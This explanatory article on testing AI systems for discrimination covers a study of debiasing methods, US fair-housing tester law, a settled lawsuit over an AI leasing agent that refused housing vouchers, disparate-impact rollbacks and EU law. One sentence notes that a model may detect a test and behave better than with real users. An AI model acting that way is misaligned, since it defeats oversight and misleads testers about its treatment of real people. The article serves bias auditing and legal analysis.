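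The most successful method estimated how well the replies to each version would have scored if the model had written both for the same person. Software swapped words such as "she" and "he" before the reward model scored the replies. Three judge models gave this method the highest ratings for open-ended replies. Those ratings are less reliable because the judges knew which group each prompt named and their agreement with one another was only fair after allowing for chance. All four methods slowed the growth of the differences, but none kept the model as even-handed as it had been before reinforcement learning.

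It is unclear whether the training carried over to names, which were not among the cues in the training pairs. The researchers tested names with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. But even the model with no special training looked less biased on BBQ than it had at the start, and the methods hardly differed, so these results can't show that the training carried over. The researchers also used names in a set of yes-or-no decisions, but their published comparison of the methods on those decisions covers only explicit descriptions. The study did not test dialect.

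If a model was trained on swapped words, passing a test that swaps the same kind of words is weak evidence about how it responds to names or dialect. Testers should ask developers which cues they used in training, and keep some names, scenarios and types of cue private. They should score open-ended replies as well as fixed answers. A model may also detect a test and behave better than it does with real users.

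### Testers in US courts

Under US housing law, testers can sue in their own right. The Fair Housing Act gives "any person" a right to truthful information about available housing. In the leading case, *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a tester who receives unlawful false information has suffered an injury and can claim damages, even if she expected to be lied to.

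Government lawyers use testers too. In June 2024, the Department of Justice filed a complaint against companies linked to the builder Toll Brothers over homes that lacked required accessibility features. The complaint relied partly on evidence from the department's Fair Housing Testing Program.

Private groups can test on a large scale. Han (2026), in *Greystar faces 114 housing voucher discrimination complaints*, reported that the non-profit Housing Rights Initiative had accused the property manager Greystar of refusing housing vouchers in six states and Washington, D.C. The complaints followed tests that began in October 2025. In an earlier lawsuit against landlords and brokers around Boston, the group said its testers had posed as voucher holders and asked about advertised flats. Massachusetts forbids landlords to turn tenants away for using a voucher, so an outright refusal was evidence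 even without a second arm for comparison.

The court in *Havens* did not have to decide who can sue when the tester is simulated. A simulated Lakisha isn't a person and can't suffer an injury. The person or organisation that ran the test might sue, or use the results to support the claim of a real user who got the same treatment.

### The case against an AI leasing agent

A lawsuit near Chicago involved both a real user and an investigation by testers. Elizabeth Richardson, a Black woman with a federal housing voucher, asked about an apartment in a complex managed by Harbor Group. An AI leasing agent on the company's website told her it would not accept her voucher. She complained to a local fair-housing group, which investigated for more than six months. WBEZ's *Lawsuit alleges AI was used to discriminate against renters using housing vouchers* reports that the group found over 100 automated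 replies turning away people who asked about vouchers.

Richardson and the group sued Harbor Group and PERQ, which supplied the software, in September 2023. The complaint alleged that the defendants had "intentionally employed" the system, according to The Daily Northwestern's *Open Communities lawsuit alleges racial, income-based housing discrimination* (2023). Open Communities' *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023) also argued that the refusals had a discriminatory effect on Black renters, who make up 78% of voucher holders in Illinois and 85% in the Chicago area.

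The parties settled in January 2024. Open Communities (2024) announced that the defendants would not reject applicants solely for their source of income and would accept two years of monitoring. Evanston Now's *Fair housing group wins voucher discrimination settlement* adds that Harbor Group agreed to report voucher applications and denials in eight states. PERQ agreed not to provide clients with automated leasing services whose replies break the Fair Housing Act by automatically denying housing to voucher holders. The defendants admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlement left no ruling on when a chatbot's replies amount to discrimination.

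A standard name test would have missed the racial disparity, because the leasing agent treats Emily and Lakisha the same as long as both or neither mention a voucher. It refuses anyone who mentions one. But suppose 1,000 Black renters and 1,000 white renters write to the agent, and 30% of the Black renters and 5% of the white renters have vouchers. The agent would turn away 300 Black renters and 50 white renters. A tester could detect this by letting voucher status vary with race in the test conversations, or by asking the agent whether the landlord accepts vouchers.

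### The rules in late 2026

Whether a policy like that is unlawful can depend on disparate impact, from which US federal agencies have continued to retreat. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* dates one major step to December 2025, when the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the law against discrimination in federally funded programmes. Several agencies have followed in 2026:

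| Agency | Change |
|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | Ended enforcement of disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported in August |
| Health department | Dropped disparate impact in a final rule under Title VI, as KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) explains |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Removed or narrowed three protections in its fair-lending rules, which two organisations challenged in court on 29 October, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* |

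The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on unintentional discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

HUD (2026), the federal housing department, has proposed repealing its disparate impact rules, but an agency cannot change court rulings. Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) advises housing providers that they would remain liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act because courts have recognised such claims. States can also act, and Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that 14 state attorneys general promised in September to keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and health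 care.

Enforcement also depends on the groups that investigate complaints and run tests. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA)'s *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) describes how the administration's attempts to cut their funding forced some to close temporarily and most to reduce services. These groups and the Justice Department handled 20,805 housing complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 in 2024, but NFHA warns that the fall doesn't mean there was less discrimination.

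Few laws specify how to test an AI system for discrimination. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in 2023, required employers to commission yearly audits of automated hiring tools. Those audits compare selection rates by sex and race, so they are closer to a measure of disparate impact than to a counterfactual test.

The EU's definition of direct discrimination suits counterfactual tests better. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination occurs when someone is treated less favourably, because of racial or ethnic origin, than another person "would be treated in a comparable situation". Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to prove there was none. A well-run name test could establish such facts. The directive also covers indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. The AI Act of 2024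 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, but it doesn't prescribe a name test or a margin.

### What a test can show about intent

A counterfactual test measures cause and effect, not the intent that US law requires for disparate treatment. If a chatbot reliably quotes a larger deposit when only the renter's name is changed to Lakisha, the test shows that the name caused the difference. It doesn't show that anyone at the letting agency wanted this or knew about it, since the model may have learned the association from its training data.

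The Harbor Group complaint avoided part of this difficulty by alleging that the companies had programmed the refusals in advance, which requires a human decision. For a pattern that a model learned by itself, a claimant would need other evidence, such as the company's instructions to the chatbot or what its staff did after seeing the test results. If a company learns that its chatbot charges Black renters more and keeps using it, the claim that nobody meant to discriminate becomes harder to believe.

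Passing a test doesn't rule out discriminatory intent. A landlord who wanted fewer Black tenants could tell a chatbot to refuse vouchers and never mention race. The chatbot would treat Emily and Lakisha identically, and only the landlord's reasons for the rule would reveal the intent.
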